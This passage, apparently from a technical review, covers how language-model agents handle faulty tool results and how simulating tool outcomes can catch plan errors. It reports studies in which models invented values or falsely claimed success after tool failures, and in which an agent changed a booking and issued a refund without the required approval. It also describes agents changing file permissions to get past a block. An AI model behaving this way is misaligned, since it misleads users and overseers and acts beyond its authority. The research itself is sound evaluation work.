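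*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) varied the remaining evidence, also on HotpotQA. When every search returned wrong evidence, agents did worse than with no evidence from tools, even if the wrong passages were plausible ones from the same question's reading material. When only early evidence was misleading and later calls could return clean results, agents did better than without tools, but still worse than with clean evidence throughout. Other evidence can come from the user's input, such as the images in the study by Liu and colleagues. In that study, the agent usually kept a correct answer when a tool was wrong.

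The two benchmarks also differ in how later steps use the wrong value. A search agent writes a new query at each step and can phrase it so that the error does not matter. A ToolMaze agent often passes the value straight into another tool. For example, if a weather tool wrongly returns −50 °C, a converter correctly turns it into −58 °F, and the agent emails that figure. No later step checks the weather again, so the agent has to catch the error before it calls the converter.

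Finally, the benchmarks count different things as recovery. The HotpotQA study counts any run that ends with the right answer, even if the agent ignored or never used the altered result. ToolMaze requires the agent to retry, switch tools or stop. The HotpotQA study also selected runs that had already succeeded once, which removes questions the agent could not have answered anyway. This selection explains only a small part of the gap, because Claude's success rate in ToolMaze under transient silent faults was less than a tenth of its fault-free rate.

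The HotpotQA result is the better guide to research tasks, where an agent consults many overlapping sources. ToolMaze is closer to a pipeline of dependent steps, where the agent gets each value from a single tool and acts on it.

### Invented values and explanations

Sometimes the tool returns no usable result and the agent makes one up. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) studied this with requests such as the balance of a fictional bank account or a patient's latest haemoglobin value. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to call the right tool, but the tool returned an unusable result on every attempt, so the only correct response was to report the failure.

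The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result could not support, repeated a garbled string as if it were the balance, or declined for a false reason, such as a lack of permission to view balances. Their main analysis excluded requests for information that the tool did not claim to provide, which left 688 of the 1,024 items. With an ordinary prompt telling the model to base its answer on the tool's value, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate depended mainly on how the failure appeared.

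| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| A placeholder saying that the value was redacted | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| A result without the requested field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error or timeout message | 0% |

All the results except those in the last row had the status "ok". The model answered dishonestly most often when something else appeared where the value should have been. Almost all the dishonest responses asserted a value. Less than 2% of responses gave a false reason for declining.

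Sethi and colleagues then added what they describe as a one-sentence instruction, which required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest responses fell from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to six (0.87%). Asking the model to verify the result without naming a failure state reduced the rate less, to 6.5% when they added this request to the prompt and to 4.5% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool.

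The researchers conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. They audited nine popular agent frameworks and found that none of the standard prompts included instructions for what to do after a tool failure. Adding the status line to three of these prompts reduced dishonesty in all three. For CrewAI, the rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% on subject areas that the researchers had not used to choose the instruction.

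The status line adds little enough overhead to be worth trying, but the experiment didn't measure its main drawback, the risk that a model will mark usable results as FAILED. Every tool result in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The instruction also lists what should count as a failure, including empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. These closely match the faults in the test, so the list itself may account for some of the improvement. It doesn't cover a plausible but wrong balance.

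A model may report success even after an explicit error. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. With an ordinary prompt, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. Most of the requests put pressure on the model, which helps explain why the rate was higher than the 0% in the previous experiment. Some demanded a choice between fixed options, and others asked the model to hide the failure. In the three models tested first, the forced-choice tasks produced false claims of success in 85% of responses, while neutral requests produced almost none.

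A plain instruction to be open about failures reduced false claims of success to 9.3%. A required format with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced them to 0.8%. Human annotators also judged 98.8% of the responses useful, compared with 74.9%. As in the status line experiment, the tool worked in none of the tasks, so the experiment could not test whether the format makes agents doubt good results.

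An agent can also invent a reason to believe a result. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases in which a model used a tool and still chose a wrong answer. In 34.6% of them, the model chose an answer that the tool's evidence contradicted. In another 24.6%, the model treated irrelevant evidence as support. Confidence was little help in finding these errors, because the model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 80% in 98.2% of them.

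Kaynar and colleagues found little sign that agents invent answers after several failed attempts to get real ones. When a persistent fault made a call fail visibly, agents that repeated the call three or more times gave a confident wrong answer in 7% of runs and reported failure or gave no result in 82%. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 28% of those runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for when an agent accepts such data on first contact and builds its answer on it.

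### Wrong reports and wrong actions

So far the damage has mostly been a false statement to the user. If an agent tells a nurse the dose is 50 mg instead of 15 mg, the nurse may still question it. But an agent can also take a wrong action, such as writing 50 mg into the patient's record, where the error remains after the conversation ends. Any agent that later reads the record encounters a silent fault, because the tool works correctly but returns the wrong dose.

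Many tests of tool use would miss the difference because they grade the agent's calls or its final message. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment that checks the records an agent leaves behind. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and internal support for a bank and a consulting firm. The agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows company policy, and changes records through tools. A program then compares the final records with the required state. It accepts any route to that state and rejects missing, wrong or extra changes.

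An agent can give a wrong report without taking a wrong action. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent finds the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, which the traveller discovers at check-in.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes the opposite failure, in which an agent accurately reports an action it had no authority to take. A traveller wanted to change a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, a change that required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money, marked the request as solved and told the traveller it was done.

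Microsoft also measured how many failures a reviewer would miss by checking only the agent's last message and tool calls, without looking at the records. Twelve models failed 79,853 of 121,680 attempts. In 67% of the failures, the agent's last message indicated that the work was complete, the agent had called at least one tool that changes records, and its last tool call had returned no explicit error.

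The database differed from the required state in 99% of the failures. A field had the wrong value in 78%, the agent had made a change that nobody asked for in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%. These figures overlap because one run can contain several errors.

ThinkingBox does not inject faults, and many of the failures began with the agent's own mistakes, so these numbers do not measure how often a wrong tool result leads to a wrong action. They do show a familiar pattern in how errors spread. Li and colleagues assigned each failed run one main type of failure, and on average 80% were failures to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the step had worked. Later calls can then succeed, so a final tool response without errors is weak evidence that the whole run succeeded.

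Kimi-K3 completed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 68 every time. Repeating a task is a weaker remedy for such failures when the agent takes actions than when it reports answers. An agent can answer a question several times and compare the answers. It can also repeat actions safely in ThinkingBox, which restores the original records before each attempt. In a working business, a failed first attempt may already have issued a refund, and a second attempt could issue another.

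Recovering from a fault can be a wrong action. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files that the system had refused to open, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on this fault rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. That counted as successful recovery because the block was an injected fault, but in an office, someone may have restricted the file on purpose.

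## Simulating the outcomes of a plan before running it

An agent that has already issued a refund can't safely start the task again, so it helps to find mistakes in a plan before the first real call. One way is outcome simulation, in which a language model reads the first planned call and the tool's description, then writes the result the tool would probably return. The agent tries its next call on that simulated result and continues to the end of the plan. If one step can't use the previous step's result, the plan fails in simulation, which uses only some computing time.

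Researchers often call the predicting model a world model, meaning a model of how an environment responds to an action. The survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The agent first uses a world model to predict the next page, then revises its plan if the predicted page shows an error or an unintended charge.

### Simulated tools as a safety test

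Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu in 2023 to look for risky behaviour in agents using simulated tools. GPT-4 wrote the responses of 311 tools for services such as banking, patient records and smart locks. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the 144 test cases gave the agent harmless but incomplete instructions. The simulator could create circumstances in which a careless agent was likely to cause harm.

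According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), simulation with ToolEmu took about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in real test environments, and human reviewers accepted 68.8% of the failures it found as real risks. The paper calls the 31.2% that reviewers rejected a false positive rate, but this figure does not measure how often ToolEmu reports a failure in a safe run.

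Developers still use simulated tools for testing. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a customer service company that tests new versions of its agents this way before customers use them. A batch of 100 simulated runs took less than ten minutes, and the tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading tool calls. They did not test how the real back-end systems behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses simulated tools to forecast how a new model will behave after release. In all these cases, developers use the simulation results, but the agent never sees them while it works for a user.

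### How Gecko and GATS work

In *Gecko*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use simulation to improve the agent's plan during the task. A planning model writes tool calls, and the simulator, also called Gecko, responds to each one in place of the real tool. Their method, Grounding Agent Test-Time Scaling (GATS), uses the simulator to repair plans.

Gecko first checks the call against the tool's schema with fixed rules. The tool must exist, every required argument must be present, no unknown arguments may appear, and each value must have the right type and fall within any stated range or list. A language model then checks requirements that appear only in the tool's description. For example, a stock price tool's schema may accept any text, while its description specifies a ticker symbol. "Apple Inc." passes the fixed rules, but the model should reject it because the tool needs "AAPL". If either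 check fails, the planner receives an error message that explains the problem without giving the right value.

If the call passes, another prompt produces a response that fits the schema and agrees with earlier results. Gecko also keeps a written summary of the task's state and updates it after each call. If the summary lists three apples in a shopping cart and a tool removes one, the updated summary lists two. Later responses draw on this summary, so a tool that lists the cart's contents should also report two apples.

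When the planner finishes, a judge decides whether the plan achieved its purpose. The judge uses a checklist, usually of four to eight items, that a language model derives from the user's request and any company policy. In one example, the user wants a new folder inside an existing folder called "document", but the first attempt creates it beside "document". No call fails, but the final state does not match the checklist, so the judge rejects the attempt and lists what remains to be done.

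The next attempt begins from a copy of the original starting state, so the misplaced folder is no longer there. The whole loop looks like this:

```
feedback = none
repeat until the retry budget runs out:
    state = copy of the starting state
    until the planner has finished:
        call = planner(task, results so far, feedback)
        if the rules or the checking model reject the call:
            give the planner an error message
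        else:
            result = simulate(call, schema, state)
            state  = update(state, call, result)
            give the planner the result
    verdict = judge(checklist, calls, results, state)
    if verdict is "completed":
        run the real agent with this plan as guidance, then stop
    feedback = the failed plan and the unmet items
run the real agent without guidance
```

The real agent receives the successful plan at the top of the user's message, with instructions to call the real tools and replace any simulated values with their results, so it can depart from the plan if a real result differs from the simulated one.

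If every simulated attempt fails, the last line of the GATS loop lets the agent proceed as if no simulation had taken place. That makes sense in a benchmark, where an unfinished task scores zero. If the agent makes payments, though, a developer might prefer, for safety, that it stop and ask the user.

### Gecko's results

Zhang and colleagues tested GATS on version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCLv3), the benchmark Kraishan took tasks from. GATS raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 76.93% to 84.62%. Nearly half of that gain came from tasks with several user requests, where accuracy rose from 61% to 72%. About a third came from requests that none of the available tools could serve, where the right response is to call no tool. Newer models also improved; GPT-5.5, for example, rose from 75.63% to 81.11%.

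The second benchmark, τ²-bench, has 114 retail and 50 airline tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, follows company policy and changes records. GPT-5.5 improved from 85.5% to 87.9%. Its gain on the airline tasks was two points, equivalent to one task in 50, so this is weak evidence that a strong model benefits. GPT-5-mini gained more, from 65.3% to 71.8%.

For these τ²-bench results, Gecko simulated only the tools that change records. Tools that only read data ran on the benchmark's real database, because the simulator had no way to determine which flights were available or what a customer had ordered. When Gecko simulated every tool, GPT-5-mini scored 67.4%, and its gain was about a third of the gain with real lookups. An agent that can safely look up real data while planning should therefore do so.

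GATS uses more computation than an ordinary run, so it is fairer to compare it with other methods that also use extra computation. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the BFCLv3 tasks with several requests.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per task | Real tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 61.0% | 30,200 | 7.33 |
| All of Gecko's functions in one prompt | 58.0% | 61,600 | 7.46 |
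| Majority vote among five candidates | 66.0% | 129,300 | 8.67 |
| GATS | 72.0% | 108,700 | 6.69 |

GATS beat the majority vote with fewer tokens, although it used 3.6 times as many as GPT-4o alone. On simple tasks with one request, allowing up to three retries raised accuracy from 92.25% to 96.50%, but it also raised the average time from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents per task. Most of the accuracy gain came from the first retry.

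Removing the judge's feedback reduced Gecko's accuracy the most. On the tasks with several requests, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.5%, almost the same as GPT-4o alone. Without that feedback, Gecko accepted any attempt that contained a tool call. Removing the argument checks lowered accuracy to 70.5%, and removing the state summary lowered it to 68.0%. Simulated results are therefore of little use unless something compares them with what the user wanted.

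The judge is fairly accurate. When it saw simulated results, it accepted 91.3% of GPT-4o's correct solutions and rejected 87.5% of the incorrect ones. With real results, it accepted 96.7% of the correct solutions and rejected the same share of incorrect ones. A rough calculation suggests that repairing plans is harder than judging them. GPT-4o alone fails 39 of every 100 tasks, and a judge this accurate would flag about 34 of those failures, but GATS adds only 11 successes. The estimate is loose because GATS may also spoil some correct plans, and the real agent may not follow the plan it receives.

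Detection is weaker for individual arguments. Gecko caught every argument that broke a schema rule and accepted every correct one. It caught 63% to 71% of semantic errors, such as a company name in place of a ticker, depending on the checking model, and the rest reached the simulated tool. These misses may be partly due to the prompt, which instructs the model to accept doubtful arguments. This instruction also avoids false alarms.

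Gecko's simulation is a chain of dependent steps, so an early wrong response can cause errors in later steps. For tasks with several requests, Zhang and colleagues limit this by running the real tools at the end of each turn, so the next simulation starts from the correct state. The planner, the simulator and the judge also usually run on the same model, so all three may misinterpret a request in the same way.

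The errors that GATS corrected were mostly the agent's own. With GATS, GPT-4o completed 28 multi-request tasks that it had failed alone. Of its original plans for those tasks, 16 were incomplete, 12 had wrong arguments and nine used the wrong tool, with some overlap. Preventing these mistakes is useful because they can start a cascading error, but none of these categories is a silent fault.

### ARTIS: several simulated attempts and one real run

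*ARTIS* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent simulate up to a set number of plans, usually five. The agent can write them in parallel, or one after another so that it can learn from each attempt before the next. It evaluates each attempt, condenses all of them into one written recommendation, then performs the task once with real tools. Unlike Gecko, which passes on a single successful plan, ARTIS also passes on lessons from failed plans.

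In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, repeatedly tried out plans before acting. Accuracy rose steadily with more attempts when the trial runs used the benchmark's real tools, which the researchers could reset, but it fell below the level achieved without simulation when Qwen3-8B predicted the tool responses itself.

Zeng and colleagues therefore trained a separate simulator on about 50,000 real tool calls and their outcomes. Most calls succeed, so a model trained on ordinary data learns mainly to predict success. To counter this, they gave each example a weight

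$$w(a, o) \propto \frac{1}{\text{freq}(\text{tool}(a), \text{type}(o))}$$

Here $a$ is the call, $o$ is the outcome, and the frequency is how often that tool produced that type of outcome. All of a tool's successes count as one type, and each kind of failure is its own type. If the data has 900 successes for a tool and ten "file not found" errors, each error has 90 times the weight of each success, so the two types contribute equally to training.

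| Simulator used by ARTIS | Accuracy of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with extended reasoning | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary training | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, training weighted towards failures | 29.5% |
| The real tools | 30.5% |

The untrained simulator did better here than in the first experiment, probably because the full method includes the written recommendation. With weighted training, ARTIS did almost as well as it could by rehearsing on the real tools. However, the training data included tools from BFCL, the benchmark that supplied these test tasks, so the simulator had already been trained on the behavior of many of the tools. It might do worse with a company's private software.

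On all four BFCL categories with several requests, ARTIS raised Qwen3-8B from 12.9% to 18.8% and Qwen3-32B from 21.8% to 30.5%. Part of this gain came from thinking longer, since a comparison method in which the agent drafted and criticised each call several times without simulating results reached 16.5% and 27.0%. Simulation therefore added about two to four points beyond revision. The gains on ACEBench, another benchmark, were much larger (from 10% to 40% for Qwen3-8B), but every score for completed tasks in that comparison is a multiple of five, which suggests a test of only about 20 tasks.

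ARTIS uses much more compute than the agent alone. With five attempts, Qwen3-8B and the simulator made ten times as many model calls and generated 34 times as much text. Accuracy peaked at ten attempts and was lower at 12 and 15. In tasks that needed only one step, the method made little difference or lowered accuracy. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 70.5% to 67.5% on ACEBench. Zeng and colleagues suggest that inaccurate feedback led the model to change correct answers. Weak models may gain nothing from any simulator. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 11.0% to 6.5% even when it made its practice attempts with the real tools, because it could not judge those attempts well enough.

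### When the real run cannot depart from the plan

In GATS and ARTIS, the agent still reads each real result before it chooses its next call. In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) instead tested an agent that worked out a complete plan in simulation and then executed it without changes. They compared it with an agent that planned as it went, using 24 tasks that require tools from two or three servers. Another model, o4-mini, graded the runs out of 100.

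When GPT-OSS-120B planned in simulation, its score for correct parameters rose from 31 to between 40 and 66, depending on the search method and the model that simulated the tools. But its score for fulfilling the task fell from 47 to between 31 and 39. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger planner, the task score fell from 67 to between 42 and 51. The agents that planned in simulation made far fewer real calls, so they had less chance to discover that something was missing. With GPT-OSS-120B, they averaged at most about three real calls per task, against seven without simulation, and used between 1.7 and six times as many tokens. With Claude, five of the six set-ups used between 3% fewer and 25% more tokens than the agent that planned as it went, and the sixth used almost seven times as many.

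Ganapavarapu and Patel report that every real call succeeded when the agent had planned in simulation. Without simulation, 78% of calls succeeded for GPT-OSS-120B. The perfect score may be because their published algorithm records only successful calls. The comparison is also small, as their token totals imply that some set-ups covered only eight or nine of the 24 tasks. Even so, the drop in task fulfilment appeared in every set-up with both planners, which is a good reason to let the agent revise its plan as real results arrive.

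A simulator can also help an agent decide when to stop. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) first checks the plan's dependency graph against rules, such as that each step must depend only on earlier ones. A simulator then predicts the outcome of the first step, the first two steps, and so on, until another model classifies the user's question as answerable. In 261 industrial maintenance scenarios, the method cut tool calls from 11.8 to 6.8 per run and raised the share of accomplished tasks from 64% to 71%. In the published pseudocode, however, the final answer is the simulator's prediction. Unless that prediction is based on data from real calls, the user may receive an invented value that looks like a tool result.

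All these systems include simulation as a fixed step. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) instead gave agents a simulator as an optional tool. Many agents rarely used it, and those that did use it often considered only one possible future or overrode the prediction with their own confident reasoning.

### SIMMER: a kitchen with exact rules

A simulator can be a rule-based program instead of a language model. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) simulates a kitchen using explicit rules, with 77 actions and 262 objects. Each action has preconditions and effects. For instance, the agent must have empty hands to grab an object, and it holds the object afterwards. A program carries out the plan line by line and updates the state of every object, so the outcome never depends on a language model's prediction.

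The rules distinguish two types of failure. An immediate failure breaks a precondition, as when the agent tries to chop lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure breaks no precondition but spoils the result. Suppose the agent slices raw chicken, cooks it, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. In this small example of a cascading error, every action works but the salad is unsafe. The program tracks the contamination from the chicken to the board to the vegetables and reports it in an audit at the end of the plan.

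Six language models each wrote plans for 100 recipes. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17 plans free of any failure. Latent failures appeared in 56 of GPT-5.4's plans, 32 of Gemini's and 29 of Claude Opus 4.6's.

Lu and colleagues then asked the models to simulate the kitchen themselves. Before each action, the model had to predict how the state would change, check for broken preconditions or hazards, and revise the action if it found any. GPT-5.4's failure-free plans rose from 13 to 54, and its latent failures fell from 1.11 to 0.34 per plan. Claude's latent failures fell from 1.06 to 0.30 per plan, but the number of its plans with at least one latent failure fell only from 29 to 20. A single review of the finished plan reduced the number of plans with latent failures slightly more, to 14 for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude.

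When GPT-5.4 acted step by step and saw the updated state after each action, immediate failures fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. This feedback contained no warning about contamination, and the extra actions the model took to fix other problems created more chances for contamination.

Predicting the state was not enough to prevent latent failures either. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.13 latent failures per plan when it tracked the state without looking for hazards, and 0.55 when it looked for hazards without tracking the state. Gecko's results without its judge support the same conclusion. A simulation can contain all the evidence of a problem, but the agent also needs a rule or an objective to recognize the problem.

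Hand-written rules are exact but cover only what their designers included. SIMMER detects contamination because its rules describe how contamination spreads. It would not detect an allergen unless someone added a rule for it. A developer would also have to build a new simulated world for each new field.

### Simulating the speech chain

Gecko cannot simulate the full chain from text to speech to transcript to translation, because it handles only tools that return text. Nobody appears to have published a simulator that predicts the audio a tool would return. The closest systems simulate a caller's speech, as Ray and colleagues did in τ-Voice. *SpeechGym* (2026) uses simulated speech to train voice agents, and *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests them with simulated phone calls. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) extends simulated tools to images.

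A developer could work around the gap by having the simulated text-to-speech tool return a file name and recording the spoken words in the task state. The simulated recogniser would then write its transcript from those words. The table shows how a simulator designed like Gecko would probably handle several faults in such a chain, based on its design rather than on tests.

| Fault | Likely outcome in simulation |
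|---|---|
| The call to the recogniser lacks a required language setting | The rules reject the call |
| The recogniser receives text instead of audio | The rules reject it if the schema separates the two types; if audio is a file path, only the checking model can notice |
| The speech is English and the setting is Spanish | The rules accept it; the judge may notice if the checklist mentions the language |
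| The translator receives the output of the wrong step | The translation lacks the requested content, so the judge probably rejects the plan |
| The plan sends known text through speech for no reason | The simulated transcript matches the original, so the detour looks harmless |
| The recogniser hears "fifteen" as "fifty" | The simulated transcript probably says "fifteen" |

Simulation is good at finding the first four faults because the planned calls, the schemas and the user's request together contain enough information to reveal them. If the language setting is optional, though, the rules will accept a call without it, and the tool may silently use a default language.

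The misheard dose is different because the plan is correct and the fault arises in the audio. A simulated recogniser works from the sentence that the text-to-speech tool received, not from audio, and the most natural transcript of that sentence is the sentence itself. Gecko's prompt reinforces this tendency with instructions not to contradict earlier results, to invent realistic data when a lookup would otherwise find nothing, and to report success for changes unless they conflict with the known state.

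Even if a simulator made realistic mistakes, the agent couldn't use it to determine whether the transcript it is about to translate contains an error. Suppose the real recogniser gets the dose wrong in 5% of runs, and a simulated one does so equally often but independently. In 4.75% of cases the real transcript is wrong and the simulated one is right, and in only 0.25% are both wrong. The simulation does show what kind of error can happen.

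Deliberate mistakes are still useful for testing whether a plan can handle them. ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations* documents an experimental feature of Google's toolkit for building agents. With this feature, a developer can choose exactly what a tool returns. The developer could make the recogniser return "fifty milligram" and see whether the agent objects before it translates the dose. If it doesn't, the plan needs a step that compares the numbers in the transcript with those in the original text. To cover more errors than one person can think of, the developer could generate them automatically. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey of methods for correcting transcripts, describes how researchers produce realistic recognition errors from text by swapping in words that sound alike or by copying the error patterns of real recognisers.

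For the speech chain, running the real speech tools during planning is probably better than simulating them. Synthesising and transcribing a sentence changes no records, so the agent can run both tools for real, as Zhang and colleagues did with database lookups, and simulate only a later step that does change something, such as writing the dose into a patient's file. A transcript with "fifty" would then appear before that step, while the agent still has the user's "15 mg" to compare it with. The agent should pass the transcript it has compared to the translator, because running the recogniser again could produce a new error.

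## When the simulated outcome is itself wrong

If a simulated speech recogniser writes "fifteen" where the real one will write "fifty", the agent has a plausible but unchecked result, the problem that simulation was supposed to solve. A wrong simulated result can lead to a false approval, where the simulation passes a plan that will fail, or a false rejection, where it rejects a plan that would have worked.

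### The cost of each error

A false approval does the most harm when the plan contains a step that the agent can't undo, such as a payment. It is less harmful if the agent still reads each real result and can change course. A false rejection at first wastes only the computation needed for another attempt, but it becomes more serious if the new plan is worse than the old one or if the agent gives up on a task it could have done.

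In the Gecko tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the judge rejected more correct plans with simulated tool results than with real ones, but did not approve more incorrect plans. The ratio of the two errors also depends on how often the planner is right. The table applies the judge's error rates with simulated results (8.7% of correct plans rejected, 12.5% of incorrect ones approved) to 100 plans from GPT-4o, which was right 61% of the time, and to 100 from a hypothetical planner that is right 95% of the time.

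| Outcome | Planner right 61% of the time | Planner right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Good plan approved | 55.7 | 86.7 |
| Good plan rejected | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| Bad plan rejected | 34.1 | 4.4 |
| Bad plan approved | 4.9 | 0.6 |

About one in seven of the simulator's rejections is a mistake with the weaker planner, compared with about two in three with the stronger one. An agent that uses the stronger planner and always rewrites a rejected plan would therefore mostly be rewriting good plans. A simulator has to become more accurate as planners improve, or its rejections will do more harm than good.

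*State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) points out that one invented fact can spread through a simulated conversation, because each turn builds on earlier tool responses. Suppose a simulated bank lookup invents a savings account. The next simulated call returns its balance, and a third transfers money from it. Every call succeeds and the plan passes in simulation, but the real lookup will find no such account.

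The paper's remedy is an explicit record of the simulated world. The record can contain only facts that were there at the start or that were created by a tool with permission to change data. The simulator must return an error for anything else. This keeps later responses consistent with the starting facts, but someone still has to supply the right ones.

### Measuring simulator fidelity

The most direct way to measure simulator fidelity is to send the same call to the real tool and the simulated one and compare the results. Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *SynthTools* for a simulator they built to train agents. Like Gecko, the simulator checks each call before writing a response that fits the task's current state. They tested it on 20 ACEBench tools that run as fixed programs, giving the real and simulated versions the same starting state.

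The simulator's output matched the real tools' output on 151 of 161 calls (94%), and on every call for 14 of the 20 tools. Outputs counted as matching if they had the same content, even if the wording differed. In one example, two differently worded outputs both reported that a passenger had moved to a better cabin and paid 1,800 yuan.

Most of the ten mismatches arose because the two versions ran their checks in different orders. If a call has an invalid date and the user isn't logged in, one version may report the date error and the other the login error. Both errors are real, but a planner that sees only the date error will fix the date and leave out the login step.

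Matching the starting state is important because otherwise a difference could come from the data instead of the simulator. *MCP-Persona* (2026) worked backwards from 50 recorded interactions with Lark, an office software suite, to restore the state before each call. Half of these interactions had failed. The simulated tools were programs written after exploring how the real tools behave. On two measures of text overlap, their responses were about three times as similar to the real responses as those of a simulator that had only the documentation. The documentation-only simulator produced generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats. Many planning simulators also have only the documentation.

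A third approach is to have a language model grade each simulated result against the real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, did this for 2,170 examples from seven areas, including tool calls, web search, the command line and Android apps. The grader scored format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The highest average for any simulator was 58.7 out of 100. The best scores were 70.1 for tool calls and 37.8 for web search.

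Three graders all rated the simulators strongest on format and consistency and weakest on factual accuracy. Simulated results therefore tend to resemble silent faults.

These scores may overstate how useful the simulator is for judging a plan. The grader required an exact match for results the simulator could work out, such as a calculation, but accepted a plausible answer for things it could not know, such as the contents of an existing file. A plausible answer doesn't help if the plan's next step depends on the file's actual contents.

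Simulators used for training can be less accurate. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, trained agents on tool responses written by an 8-billion-parameter model. They argue that an agent can learn to request the weather in Seattle and read the reply even if the reported weather is wrong. Another model rated the quality of their simulated tools 3.77 out of 5, the lowest rating for any part of the system. Still, training raised Qwen3-8B's score on tasks with several requests from 39.9% to 46.4%. Accuracy matters when an agent acts on the result, such as when it uses the forecast to decide whether to book an outdoor venue in Seattle.

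### Why accuracy on single calls says little about a chain

By the product rule, a simulator that is right on 94% of calls gets five in a row right 73% of the time and ten in a row 54% of the time. This estimate is rough. It is too pessimistic in that some errors won't affect the plan. But every call in the SynthTools test began from a correct state, whereas each call in a simulated plan begins from a state the simulator predicted, so an error can also make later calls less accurate.

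Comparing replies can also miss errors in the predicted state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested the reply and the state separately, using 400 calls from 167 simulated services. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received the full current state and the tool's code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data. Planning simulators rarely have that much information.

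| Changes the call should make | Share of resulting states predicted correctly, range across seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 or 2 | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The range rises again at the bottom because many of the larger updates that models got right repeated one simple change. The scoring counted a whole state as wrong if any field was wrong, and some fields held values, such as the time of the call, that a simulator can't work out from the stored data. The models also ran without extended reasoning. The low scores therefore overstate how often a prediction would mislead a planner.

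More worryingly, the reply often looked right when the state was wrong. When a call should have made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still matched the real reply exactly in 50% to 64% of cases. For example, a simulated returns tool might correctly reply that it has accepted a return but fail to add the item back to stock. A later step that sells the item would then fail in simulation but work in reality. A test that compared only replies would count the returns tool as correct.

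Training a model for the task helped a little. A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained this way predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. It still predicted almost no states correctly when a call made five or more changes.

### Tools that resist simulation

A tool is hard to simulate when its result depends on information the simulator doesn't have. The most common case is a private or very large database. A language model can describe what a flight search returns, but it has no data on whether Friday's flight to Lisbon has seats left. Web search is similar, and the low search scores in *Qwen-AgentWorld* reflect this.

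Other tools give different results at different times. *Firefly* (2026) mentions weather and stock tools, as well as fortune-telling tools that return a random answer to every call. Its simulator stores real responses and returns them when the agent repeats a stored call. If the call differs only in a detail, such as the file format, a language model adapts the stored response. If the call means something different, the simulator returns an error. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones.

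Stored responses are useful for training and testing because they keep the environment the same across runs. They are less suitable for checking a plan that is about to run. A stock price stored yesterday is out of date, and an error returned for a call with no stored response may lead the agent to reject a call that the real tool would accept.

Specialised tools are also hard to simulate. One of the SynthTools examples is a calculator that prices stock options with a standard formula. A language model that simulates this tool must either do the calculation itself or make up a plausible price. The same problem arises with tools that predict protein structures or look up drug interactions. An agent calls such a tool because its model can't supply the answer, so the same model can't supply it when simulating the tool.

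Tools that process physical signals are even harder to simulate. Accents, microphones and background noise, for example, cause a speech recogniser's mistakes but do not appear in the text of a plan. None of the seven areas in *Qwen-AgentWorld* involves sound, and it represents even phone and computer screens as text.

### Real reads and simulated writes

Many tools that are hard to simulate only read data or compute something. An agent can call these tools directly while it plans, and simulate only the calls that would change something. Gecko did this in its customer service tests and got better results than when it simulated every tool.

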